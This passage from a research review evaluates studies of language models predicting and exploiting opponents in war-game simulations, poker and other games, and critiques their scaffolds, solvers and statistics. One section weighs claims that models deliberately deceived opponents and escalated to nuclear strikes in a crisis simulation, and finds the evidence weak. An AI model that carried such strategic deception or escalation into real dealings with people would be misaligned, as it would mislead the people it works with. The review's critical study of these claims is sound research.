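These errors are hard to interpret, because Payne gives no simple baseline, such as forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last action. He also counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, so a forecast of major conventional operations (80 points) would count as exact even if the opponent chose nuclear signalling (125 points).

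The models also had different opponents to predict. GPT-5.2 played one 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from that game, and they must have been fairly easy. So Claude's lower average error is only weak evidence that it was the better forecaster.

Claude, the most accurate forecaster, won every game without a deadline but lost four of the six with one, including all three against GPT-5.2. The deadline games used different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.2 played more aggressively in them, using tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game and in only 17% of the others.

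Some of the largest errors came when GPT-5.2 was about to lose. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not acted on an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. On the last turn of another game, Claude forecast conventional operations, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons and won.

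In both cases, Claude seems to have relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved so far, even though the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to gain. A player who is behind on the last turn has little reason for restraint, and a good model of the opponent would include that. However, Payne chose these examples because they were dramatic, and only 6% of Claude's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

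One of his other examples is less convincing. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, then forecast a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which is not very different from the forecast. The simulation randomly made some actions more extreme, and one such accident turned the warning into full nuclear war.

### What the models wrote about their plans

Payne concludes that the models reasoned about what their opponents believed and deliberately deceived them. He describes the models' assessments of opponents as unprompted, but the instructions required each model to assess its opponent's intentions and credibility on every turn. The written reasoning therefore shows that the models could produce these assessments, but doesn't show that they would have done so without being asked.

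The evidence for deliberate deception is mostly the gap between what the models announced and what they did. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its actions at middle levels and 60% at high levels were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

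But he grouped the turns by the action Claude took. Even if Claude's actions had differed from its announcements at random, its most aggressive actions would have exceeded them more often than its milder ones. The explanation he quotes for one large escalation mentions Claude's catastrophic military position but not any trust it had built up. Claude may simply have escalated further than it had announced when it was losing.

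The evidence that GPT-5.2 planned its surprises is also weak. Payne writes that it exploited its reputation for restraint, but he acknowledges that this may not have been intentional. GPT-5.2's own explanations mention the deadline and the territory it was losing. A model that becomes aggressive only when it is about to lose will surprise its opponents whether or not it has considered what they expect.

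Gemini wrote about its opponents' expectations, calling its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but the instructions for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, so the model may have been developing its assigned role. Its behaviour was erratic: only half of its actions matched its announcements. But it won just 4 of 12 games against the other models.

Gemini also made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, on turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike. In the scenario given to both players, the opponent was preparing to launch, and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. So although the choice looks like pre-emptive counter-play, Gemini could have made it without learning anything from how its opponent played.

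## How memory and prompting scaffolds change the result

Payne instructed each model to assess its opponent on every turn. Researchers testing for opponent modelling can give a model only the rules and the record of play, or they can add a scaffold, such as instructions like Payne's to think about the opponent, notes on earlier games, or a program that prompts the model several times before each move.

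A model that fails to counter its opponent without a scaffold may still be able to model it. GPT-4o, for example, did much better against most of the simple rock-paper-scissors bots when Cross and colleagues had it write down hypotheses and test them. Such a result shows that a model can carry out the steps of opponent modelling, though a researcher had to think of them. Failure even with a good scaffold is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than failure without one.

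A scaffold may also improve results for reasons that have little to do with the opponent. Notes may contain information from games that the bare model never saw, instructions may include useful advice about the game, and extra prompts let the model reason more. Social Chain-of-Thought seems to have helped two of three models mainly by making them less predictable.

### Poker players that keep notes

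In April 2026, Lin and Hou reported that language models playing poker developed models of their opponents only when they had persistent memory. They ran 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, playing up to 100 hands. In half of the sessions, the players could write notes to a file between hands and read them later. The prompt included poker strategy advice in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without, so each combination had five sessions.

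Claude Sonnet 4 also graded 2,950 saved copies of the notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about the opponent) to 5 (reasoning about what the opponent thinks of the player). GPT-4o regraded 127 of them, gave the same grade 79.5% of the time, and never differed by more than one level.

| Players had | Highest level in notes | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model | Gap between richest and poorest player (chips) |
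| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and advice | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 45,246 |
| Notes only | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 38,104 |
| Advice only | 0 | 14.0% | 0% | 22,535 |
| Neither | 0 | 19.8% | 0% | 21,891 |

The zeros for the highest level follow from the design. The prompt forbade players without memory to create files, so they had no notes to grade, even if they were modeling their opponents as they played. The zeros for bluffs are also weak evidence. A bluff counts as based on an opponent model only if the player bluffs because that model predicts a fold, which is hard to establish when the player hasn't written the model down. The study shows that Claude Sonnet 4 writes about its opponents when it can keep notes, but it is weak evidence that Claude needs memory to model them.

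Lin and Hou also say the opponent models emerged without prompting, but even the prompt without strategy advice told players to track their opponents. The highest levels in their table can't be true maximums, because they report that individual players often reached level 5.

The notes became more elaborate as a session went on. Players typically wrote labels such as "aggressive player" within the first seven hands and conditional predictions by hands 8 to 15. By hands 14 to 20, many were writing about what an opponent thought of them.

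### Whether notes made play more profitable

The study can't show whether notes improve play, because all three players in a session had the same set-up. One player's winnings are the others' losses, so the average profit is zero with or without notes. The gap between the richest and poorest player was about twice as large when players had notes as well as advice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and a larger gap would not mean better play.

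The average gap of 45,246 chips is also puzzling. Three players who start with 10,000 chips each have 30,000 between them, so a gap that large is possible only if players could buy more. But one session ended early because only one player was left, which suggests that they couldn't.

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, came closer to measuring the value of notes. They had three newer models play ten sessions of ten hands, once with notes from an earlier tournament and once starting with an empty notebook. In both conditions, the cards came from the same random seeds and players could update their notes after each hand. Each player started each session with 1,000 chips.

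| Model | Average result with earlier notes | With an empty notebook | Difference | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.10 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that the effect of memory depends on the model. They suggest that GPT-5.4 used the notes as a helpful starting point, while Kimi K2 relied on them too much and adjusted too little to the current game. But none of the three differences is statistically significant, so the results are compatible with notes making no difference to any of the models. For GPT-5.4, the figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 36 chips to a gain of about 265.

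The notes may also have been matched to the wrong players. The software identified opponents only by aliases, which stayed the same within a session. If it reassigned the aliases between tournaments, a note about one player would have been matched to another, and a model that relied on its notes would have done worse.

### Description or use

A player can write an accurate note and ignore it, or write a note that explains a move it had already chosen. Lin and Hou ran three checks for this.

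Players with notes varied their raise rates more from one opponent to another than players without notes did, but the confidence interval is consistent with no difference.

The second check compared each player's behaviour towards an opponent before and after the first note that labelled that opponent. Across 43 pairs, behaviour shifted by 0.51 on a combined measure of raising, bet size and folding, compared with 0.27 for players without notes at arbitrary points in the session. One of the two statistical analyses found a large effect, and the other found no significant effect (p = 0.26). The comparison may also be unfair, because labels usually appeared within seven hands and the "before" figure therefore often rests on very few hands. If a player raises a quarter of the time, the rate observed over five hands will typically be off by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 over 50 hands.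 If the arbitrary points fell later in the session, players without notes would show smaller shifts even if nobody had changed how they played.

The third check was whether the notes were true. Of 56 labels, 55.4% had the right direction, for example calling a player aggressive when that player was more aggressive than the rest of the table. That is no better than chance. More emphatic labels tended to go with more unusual opponents (correlation 0.36), so the players may have noticed that an opponent stood out without reliably working out how.

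Accurate labels would have been hard to write anyway, because all the players were copies of the same model and probably played alike. In some hands, players do seem to have used their notes. One player noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" (the fourth shared card), and later raised three times with a nine and a six until its opponent folded. But among thousands of hands, some bluffs will match a note by coincidence. A direct test would be to change the note and see whether the play changes.

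### GPT-4 and the suspicious agent

*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 through the steps of opponent modelling as it played Leduc Hold'em, a two-player poker game with a six-card deck. Each player gets one card, and one shared card is revealed between the two rounds of betting.

After each game, GPT-4 saw the opponent's card and reviewed the history to describe how the opponent tended to play. During the next game, it used that description to estimate the probability of each card the opponent might hold. It then wrote several plans, predicted how the opponent would respond to each plan for each card they might hold, estimated each plan's chance of winning and picked one. In the full version, GPT-4 also described its own play as the opponent would see it, to judge when a bluff would work.

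Over 100 games against each of four programs, GPT-4 won 142 chips from NFSP, 45 from DQN and 24 from DMC, which all learned the game by training. It lost 22 to CFR+, which approximates equilibrium play. Only the win over NFSP is clearly more than luck. When CFR+ played a copy of itself for 50 games in another part of the study, one side finished 35 chips ahead.

Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the scaffold. When GPT-4 made no inferences about the opponent's card or habits, it mostly checked and called, and lost 72 chips to DMC. When it made those inferences but didn't consider how the opponent saw GPT-4's play, it raised more but also folded more, and lost 26. With the full scaffold, it raised most often and won 24. In a comparison over 50 games, hiding the opponent's card after each game cut GPT-4's winnings against DMC from 36 to 18 chips and increased its losses to CFR+ from 16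 to 45.

The steady improvement against DMC fits the idea that each layer of reasoning helped GPT-4 exploit its opponent. But the full version also did better against CFR+, losing 22 chips where the simplest version lost 89. CFR+ plays close to equilibrium and leaves almost nothing to exploit, so that improvement must come from making fewer mistakes, or from luck. The same factors probably explain some of the improvement against DMC.

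The scaffold also depended on the model. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, it lost 200 chips to DQN and 126 to CFR+.

Suspicion-Agent had no step for scoring GPT-4's predictions, so a mistaken view of the opponent could go uncorrected as long as it sounded plausible. Several later scaffolds compare predictions with what the opponent does and keep the reasoning that led to correct predictions.

### Building an explicit model of the opponent

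Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, separate building the opponent model from using it. Their model takes the form of a diagram, with arrows leading from what the opponent can react to, through intermediate factors, to its next move. GPT-4o does all the reasoning:

1. At the start, an arrow runs from everything observable, such as the last result, straight to the opponent's next move.
2. After each move by the opponent, GPT-4o suggests why the opponent made it.
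3. A second prompt turns this explanation into a chain, for example "my last move → the opponent adjusts → the opponent's next move".
4. If the middle factor is already in the diagram, its count goes up by one. If not, the program adds it.
5. The program keeps only the factors with the highest counts.
6. To forecast the next move, GPT-4o follows the arrows and works out each factor in turn. At each step it sees similar pieces of reasoning that led to correct forecasts of this opponent.
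7. If the forecast turns out to be right, the program saves every step as an example for later. GPT-4o chooses its own move using the forecast.

The main weakness is in steps 4 and 5. The counts record how often GPT-4o has proposed an explanation, not how often that explanation has led to a correct forecast, so a wrong explanation can stay in the diagram if GPT-4o proposes it often. A forecast that is correct by luck also has all of its steps saved as good reasoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows do not represent verified causes of the opponent's behaviour.

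Tests of the scaffold's parts used a version of the number game in which the player whose guess is closest to 80% of the average wins. The opponents were copies of GPT-4o that reasoned step by step.

| Version | Forecast error | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With the starting diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate factors | 27.1% | 51% |
| With removal of rare factors | 26.9% | 54% |
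| With saved examples | 25.3% | 61% |

The starting diagram accounted for most of the improvement in the forecasts. The intermediate factors improved them by only about 3 points, yet most of the extra wins came with those factors. Small errors may matter a lot in a game where the closest number wins. But the extra reasoning may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in ways that had little to do with this particular opponent.

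GPT-4o alone is also a weak baseline. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, it won 8% of games alone and 53% with the full scaffold. It won 35% with step-by-step reasoning and 45% with a prompt to simulate the other players' reasoning, so simpler prompts provide most of the gain.

In another test, the researchers gave the finished diagram and examples to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%, and its forecast error fell from 76% to 46%. The diagram and examples must therefore contain something useful, but it could be general advice about the number game. Giving Llama a diagram built from a different opponent would show how much of the improvement was specific to the original opponent.

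### Gains from other scaffolds

In *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025) had GPT-4 keep a separate model of each other player, with a central check that the guesses were consistent with one another. In Avalon, a game with secret teams, the assassin can win at the end by identifying one opponent, Merlin. GPT-4's accuracy at this rose from 66% to 91%, averaged over five ways of prompting it. This is a large gain in inferring a hidden role, but it may rest on few cases because the assassin needs to guess only in some games.

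The scaffold also used many more prompts, because GPT-4 repeatedly revised its guess about each player. A version with a single model for all opponents is a better comparison. In another hidden-role game, using a separate model for each opponent raised the win rate by only about 5 percentage points over a single-model version.

*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) tested a scaffold in which GPT-4o keeps several hypotheses about its opponent, scores them by their predictions, and reviews what a different move would have earned. With the scaffold, GPT-4o did about as well as without it in the prisoner's dilemma, but better in rock-paper-scissors and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields. Each result averages only five runs. An earlier scaffold that only kept hypotheses often predicted the opponent's next move correctly but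 did not turn the predictions into consistent play. It also fell into mutual defection against tit-for-tat, because it chose the best reply to the predicted move without considering how its own move would affect the next round.

The scoring rule in this scaffold suits opponents that never deviate from a pattern. A hypothesis with score V moves to V + 0.3 × (r − V), where r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one, and the scaffold accepts hypotheses that score at least 0.7. One wrong prediction lowers even a score of 1 to 0.4. This did no harm against the rock-paper-scissors opponents, because they followed their rules exactly. Against a bot that follows its rule 90% of the time, the scaffold would reject the correct hypothesis about once every ten rounds.

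*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that prepares a strategy before the game begins. Copies of Qwen3.5-35B take the players' roles, and each repeatedly writes a strategy in response to a summary of the others' earlier strategies. Over 13 games and negotiations, this raised the model's average score against other methods from 0.500 to 0.533, and its worst score against an adapting attacker from 0.355 to 0.421. Because the opponents used in preparation are simulated, the gain comes from a strategy that is harder to exploit, not from information about a real opponent.

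Most of these gains come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 outplayed people at rock-paper-scissors without a scaffold, so newer models may already do much of what the older models were prompted to do.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both versions of the model should have the same history. If only one has notes from earlier games, a difference in results may show only that more evidence helps. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every method the record of the same five practice games.

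The scaffolded and bare models also need the same token budget, including tokens spent on writing notes and checking hypotheses between moves. The bare model can use its budget to reason for longer, or to produce several answers and choose the most common. Shen and colleagues partly controlled for this by limiting every repeated method to four rounds. Self-reflection and debate did no better than a single attempt in the tournament, so extra rounds alone don't explain their result. But token use still differed, because their method runs a separate copy of the model for every player.

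The most informative control would be to replace the notes with notes of the same length and style about a different opponent, or to swap the names in the real notes. If the swapped notes help as much as the real ones, the model is benefiting from general advice or from the reminder to think about its opponent. If the real notes help and the swapped ones hurt, the model is using the information about this opponent. None of the scaffold studies reports such a control, though Xie and colleagues used a similar one when they gave GPT-5.4 beliefs from unrelated matches.

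The control works only if the opponents play differently from one another. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 at the table, a note about one player might describe the other two almost as well.

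## How language models differ from solvers and trained game-playing agents

Claude Sonnet 4 filled its memory files with notes about the other poker players. The strongest poker programs keep no such notes. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both played much the same strategy against every opponent, which shows that a program can beat professionals without an opponent model.

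### How a solver learns without studying an opponent

Libratus and Pluribus computed most of their strategy in advance by playing against copies of themselves and tracking regret. For each move available in a given situation, regret is the running total of how much more the program would have earned by always making that move than it earned with the mix of moves it used.

A rule called regret matching turns these totals into probabilities. It divides each positive regret by the sum of the positive regrets, and gives every other move a probability of zero. Suppose that, with a certain hand and facing a bet, the totals are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and 0 for folding. They add up to 8, so the program plays:

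- raise: 6/8 = 0.75
- call: 2/8 = 0.25
- fold: 0/8 = 0

Suppose that the next time, raising and folding would each earn −1 and calling would earn +1. The mix earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5 on average. Raising and folding each do 0.5 worse than the mix, and calling does 1.5 better, so the totals become 5.5 for raising, 3.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. The program will now raise 61% of the time and call 39%.

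Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the family of methods behind both programs, repeats this step at every decision point in the game. It keeps separate totals for each combination of visible cards and earlier bets, and gives an update more weight when the deal and the opponent's moves are more likely to lead to that situation. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies used approaches an equilibrium, though the latest strategy may not. For example, two copies playing matching pennies can keep switching between heads and tails to beat each other, while each copy's average strategy settles close to playing each about half the time.

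Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^164 possible positions, so Libratus first solved a simplified version and then made a finer calculation for the positions that came up in play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours. Libratus used its opponents' moves in one limited way, to repair weak spots in its own strategy rather than to target theirs. Between sessions, it improved its replies to bet sizes that the professionals had often used and that its strategy had covered only roughly.

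A solver still has to estimate the opponent's hidden cards, and it does so by assuming that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. If it holds the queen in Kuhn poker and the opponent bets, it puts the chance of a jack at 1/4, even against an opponent who bluffs with every jack. So a player can infer hidden cards without modelling the particular opponent. Equilibrium play is guaranteed to be safe only with two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its record against professionals.

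### Programs built to exploit

Other researchers have tried to exploit each opponent's habits. Loki (1998) and its successor Poki (2000) combined hand-written betting rules with opponent modelling. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey et al., 2005) used the record of play to weigh many possible opponent strategies, then chose a reply to them.

Suppose, in Kuhn poker again, that you hold the queen and think the opponent is equally likely to always bluff with a jack or never to. A constant bluffer would bet with either card, while an honest player would bet only with the king, which is half the time. If the opponent bets, the chance that you face the bluffer therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The bluffer has a jack half the time, so the chance of a jack is 1/3. Calling is better than folding because this is above the break-even chance of 1/4. If the call reveals a jack, you know the opponent is the bluffer.

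Such a program can learn quickly if the real opponent resembles one of the strategies it started with, but may learn badly otherwise. It also gives up the safety of equilibrium play. Some later programs start from an equilibrium strategy and depart from it only as they gather evidence about the opponent. In an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) describes such a program, CEO-Poker, which shifts between a safe and an exploitative strategy. CEO-Poker did not beat Slumbot, a near-equilibrium program that won the 2018 computer poker championship. But one version earned much more than Slumbot did against opponents with clear weaknesses.

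### Language models against a solver

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested general-purpose models against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium solver from the poker-training company they work for. The solver had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) By comparison, the researchers put a strong professional's win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

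Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em in March 2026 or earlier, with no tools and no poker advice. The researchers corrected the results for luck with a method called AIVAT, which needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
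| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that never bets or calls | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random moves | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

Every model lost, and GPT-4o and Grok 4 did about as badly as a player who gives up every contested hand. Even so, the improvement since GPT-4 is very large for a period of less than three years.

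These losses measure only some of the models' mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose money even against a perfect opponent from moves that a player makes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock breaks even against an equilibrium program, although an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every round. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so a model loses no money in this match by having predictable habits.

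Provost and colleagues think those habits would lead to heavy losses against an opponent who did adjust. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost every other hand it played. An opponent who noticed could fold all but the strongest hands to a re-raise. This inference is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much an opponent could win this way.

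The match also gives no evidence about opponent modelling. The models treated every hand as a separate game, and an opponent so close to equilibrium offers almost nothing to exploit.

Matches between language models rank them but don't show how far any of them is from a solver. Google added two-player no-limit hold'em to its Game Arena platform in February 2026. The September paper *Game Arena* (2026) reports results for ten models. Only GPT-5.2 had the advantage over every opponent, with win rates from 57% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a win rate of 42% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 could have come first by making fewer basic mistakes, by adapting better, or both. Singla and colleagues scored seven models on nine aspects of poker, and four of the models led on at least one aspect.

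### Three kinds of error

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that language models wrote before they moved, to explain why the models lose to trained programs, and identified three kinds of error.

One difference is heuristic bias, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb without working out the odds or the range of hands the opponent may hold. GPT-5.3's re-raises look like an example. The rule "re-raise with great hands and call with good ones" is sensible for each hand on its own, but an opponent can use the pattern to infer which hands the player has.

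Language models also misunderstand facts about the game. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although an equity calculator put the hand's average share of the pot at about 60%. Stronger models make simpler mistakes, such as misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands in the match against GTO Wizard AI, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen.

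Dai and colleagues call the remaining kind of error a knowing-doing gap. For example, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote that a ten and a three were not a strong hand and that folding was best, but then raised.

To see how common the errors were, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini grade 20 explanations from each model on three scales from 0 to 2. The table shows the grades for Leduc hold'em and the models' average winnings over 100 games against each of four programs (NFSP, DQN, DMC and CFR+). The last row is for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers fine-tuned on expert examples and then on regrets from a solver.

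| Model | Uses game theory | Gets facts right | Move fits reasoning | Average chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | −9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | +14 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −45 |

Winnings follow the models' grades for facts much more closely than their grades for game theory. The fine-tuned model scored highest for game-theoretic reasoning but still lost heavily. A second fine-tuned version, which practised against itself, scored 1.89 and lost an average of 112 chips, more than before its training. Both had learned to write like professionals but still didn't play like them. Among the models without fine-tuning, the knowing-doing gap was the smallest of the three problems.

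The grades are rough. GPT-4.1 mini graded its own explanations along with the others. The researchers also cite the perfect scores that 20 "professional" explanations received as evidence that the grader agrees with human judgement, but they produced those explanations with GPT-5.

Dai and colleagues report that CFR+ beat every language model in Leduc hold'em, but GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips to it over 100 games, which could easily be luck. The result is clearer in limit hold'em, a larger game with fixed bet sizes. All eight models lost to DeepCFR, which uses a neural network to estimate regrets, with losses ranging from 57.5 to 323.5 chips. Results against the other programs varied widely. For example, o4-mini won 111 chips from DQN but lost 105 to NFSP.

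In Kuhn poker, the researchers tested only Qwen2.5-7B and its fine-tuned versions as challengers. The original model lost between 22 and 53 chips to each of the four programs. The version in the last row of the table lost 2 to CFR+ and won between 4 and 11 from each of the others, so training helped much more in three-card Kuhn than in six-card Leduc. When the researchers instead trained the same model to get its moves from a solver, it lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR in limit hold'em, but those results mostly reflect the solver's skill.

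The study concludes that sufficiently large models can exploit opponents who don't play an equilibrium strategy, and GPT-4.1 mini won 60.5 chips from DQN in Leduc. But the models chose their moves from the history of the current game, so they had very little information about how DQN plays. Sound general play against a flawed opponent explains the result without opponent modelling.

### Adding expert rules to the prompt

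Li and colleagues claim in the title of *PokerSkill* that language models can play "Expert-Level Poker without Training or Solvers". Their scaffold addresses two of the errors above by analyzing the position for the model and supplying the principle that applies.

Before each move, an ordinary program sorts the model's hand into one of 23 classes, describes the shared cards and matches the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns. It then adds relevant advice written by experienced poker players among the researchers. For the first round of betting, the advice is a table showing how often to raise, call or fold with each hand. For later rounds, each class of hand has a budget for betting and another for calling. With a pair that uses the highest shared card, the model can usually bet in two rounds and call in three, while with a middle pair it can call in only one or two. Larger bets use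 more of the budget. The program offers the moves that the remaining budget allows, and the model chooses among them.

Some of the advice is about the opponent's hidden cards. For example, if the opponent calls your bets after the third and fourth shared cards and then checks after the fifth, the advice is that they probably don't have a very strong hand, because most players would have raised earlier with one. Like the solver's inference, this one is about players in general. The conversation covers only the current hand, so the model has no information about how this opponent has played before.

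GTO Wizard AI was the only opponent in the new experiments, which ran in April and May 2026. The results are in big blinds per 100 hands, with one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

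GPT-5.5's gain of 7.5 is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Opus 4.7's gain of 8.3 could be due to chance. Opus 4.6's gain looks real given the margin in the table, but Li and colleagues took the model's ordinary-prompt result from Provost and colleagues, who give a margin about twice as large. With that margin, the gain could also be due to chance.

The last row comes from a program that always took the first move the rules allowed. It did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.5 and the rules together did clearly better than either alone, so the model contributed judgement that the rules lacked. The Claude results are too uncertain to show the same thing.

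"Expert-level" is generous, because GPT-5.5 still lost, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to −2. The claim rests largely on a separate match in which Slumbot lost 19.4 to the same opponent, and no professionals took part. "Without solvers" is true only during play, since the experts drew on years of studying solver strategies to write the tables. PokerSkill is good evidence that GPT-5.5 plays better when a program reads the position and selects the advice, but it doesn't test whether the model can learn about an opponent.

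### Scoring each decision against an equilibrium

Chip winnings are a noisy measure because a bad call sometimes wins. Kingston and colleagues instead scored every decision in their five small games against a CFR+ strategy. In each game, a perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff by exploiting this strategy.

The error in a stated belief is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the equilibrium ones. If the equilibrium belief is 25% jack and 75% king, and the stated belief is 50% for each, the error is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. The three older open models had average errors between 0.25 and 0.29, only 16% to 29% lower than the error of a player who gives every possibility the same probability.

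Some of the models' rigidity came from the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0, a model's move never changed with the situation in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At a temperature of 0.2, that number fell to 5, but the errors in the models' beliefs hardly changed.

This scoring can penalise a player for modelling the opponent correctly. For example, one opponent in the study always bet. If you hold the queen in Kuhn poker, a bet from that player gives you no information about their card, so the right belief is 50% jack. The equilibrium belief is 25%, so a model that had worked out its opponent would be given an error of 0.25, about the average in the study. The test of whether a move fits the stated belief has a similar limit, because it values later play as if both sides followed the equilibrium strategy. These scores are a good measure of distance from a solver's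 play, but not of how well a model exploits a particular opponent.

### Earning more from weak opponents

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a trained agent, MCCFR, which learned by a version of CFR that samples parts of the game instead of working through all of it. Each played against six programs in each of three games: Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, in which both players secretly bid numbered cards for a series of prizes. Five of the programs had weaknesses, such as calling almost everything or always bluffing, and the sixth played an equilibrium strategy.

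The researchers also tested the language model with an equilibrium strategy in its prompt, with an estimate of the opponent's style, and with their own scaffold, SAGE. SAGE supplies both, along with hypotheses about what the model overlooked in similar past situations. The table shows average payoffs over 360 games.

| Player | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained agent (MCCFR) | +0.91 | +0.37 | +1.08 |
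| Language model alone | +0.78 | +0.22 | +1.44 |
| With equilibrium strategy | +0.95 | +0.39 | +1.41 |
| With estimate of opponent's style | +0.93 | +0.20 | +2.05 |
| With SAGE | +1.14 | +0.49 | +2.74 |

The kind of help that worked depended on the game. In Liar's Dice, the equilibrium strategy brought the model level with the trained agent, while the estimate of the opponent's style added nothing. In Goofspiel, the estimate helped and the equilibrium strategy did not. Several opponents there followed simple bidding habits, such as copying the other player, and a player who knows the habit can prepare for the next bid. The Goofspiel result is reasonable evidence that the model could use information about its opponent, though a separate procedure in the scaffold made the estimate.

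That procedure combines two beliefs about the opponent's style, one from all past games and one from recent games:

combined belief = α × belief from all games + (1 − α) × belief from recent games

If the full record gives a 20% chance that the opponent is reckless, recent games give 80%, and α is 0.7, the combined belief is 38%. A lower α would make the model react faster to a change of style, but also to a run of unusual cards.

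On its own, the model gave probabilities for the opponent's next move that ranged from 10% to 90% in identical Leduc situations, whereas an explicit calculation gives the same answer each time.

SAGE also played the trained MCCFR agent directly, for 60 games of each type. It averaged +0.50 in Leduc, −0.13 in Liar's Dice and −0.03 in Goofspiel, none clearly different from zero. In Leduc, however, SAGE lost an average of 2.97 to the same language model with only the equilibrium strategy in its prompt. This loss is hard to explain, because a player that roughly matched MCCFR should not lose so heavily to one following equilibrium advice, and it makes the other head-to-head results less trustworthy.

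### Comparing the two kinds of player

How far language models play from equilibrium seems to depend heavily on the game. In GENSTRAT's small betting games, GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models nearly broke even against equilibrium strategies. In full no-limit hold'em, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands without help. Full hold'em is harder, but GPT-5.5 is also an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the game and how much from the model. A full hold'em match between GPT-6 Astra and a solver would help separate the two, but none of the hold'em matches described here includes a model newer than GPT-5.5.

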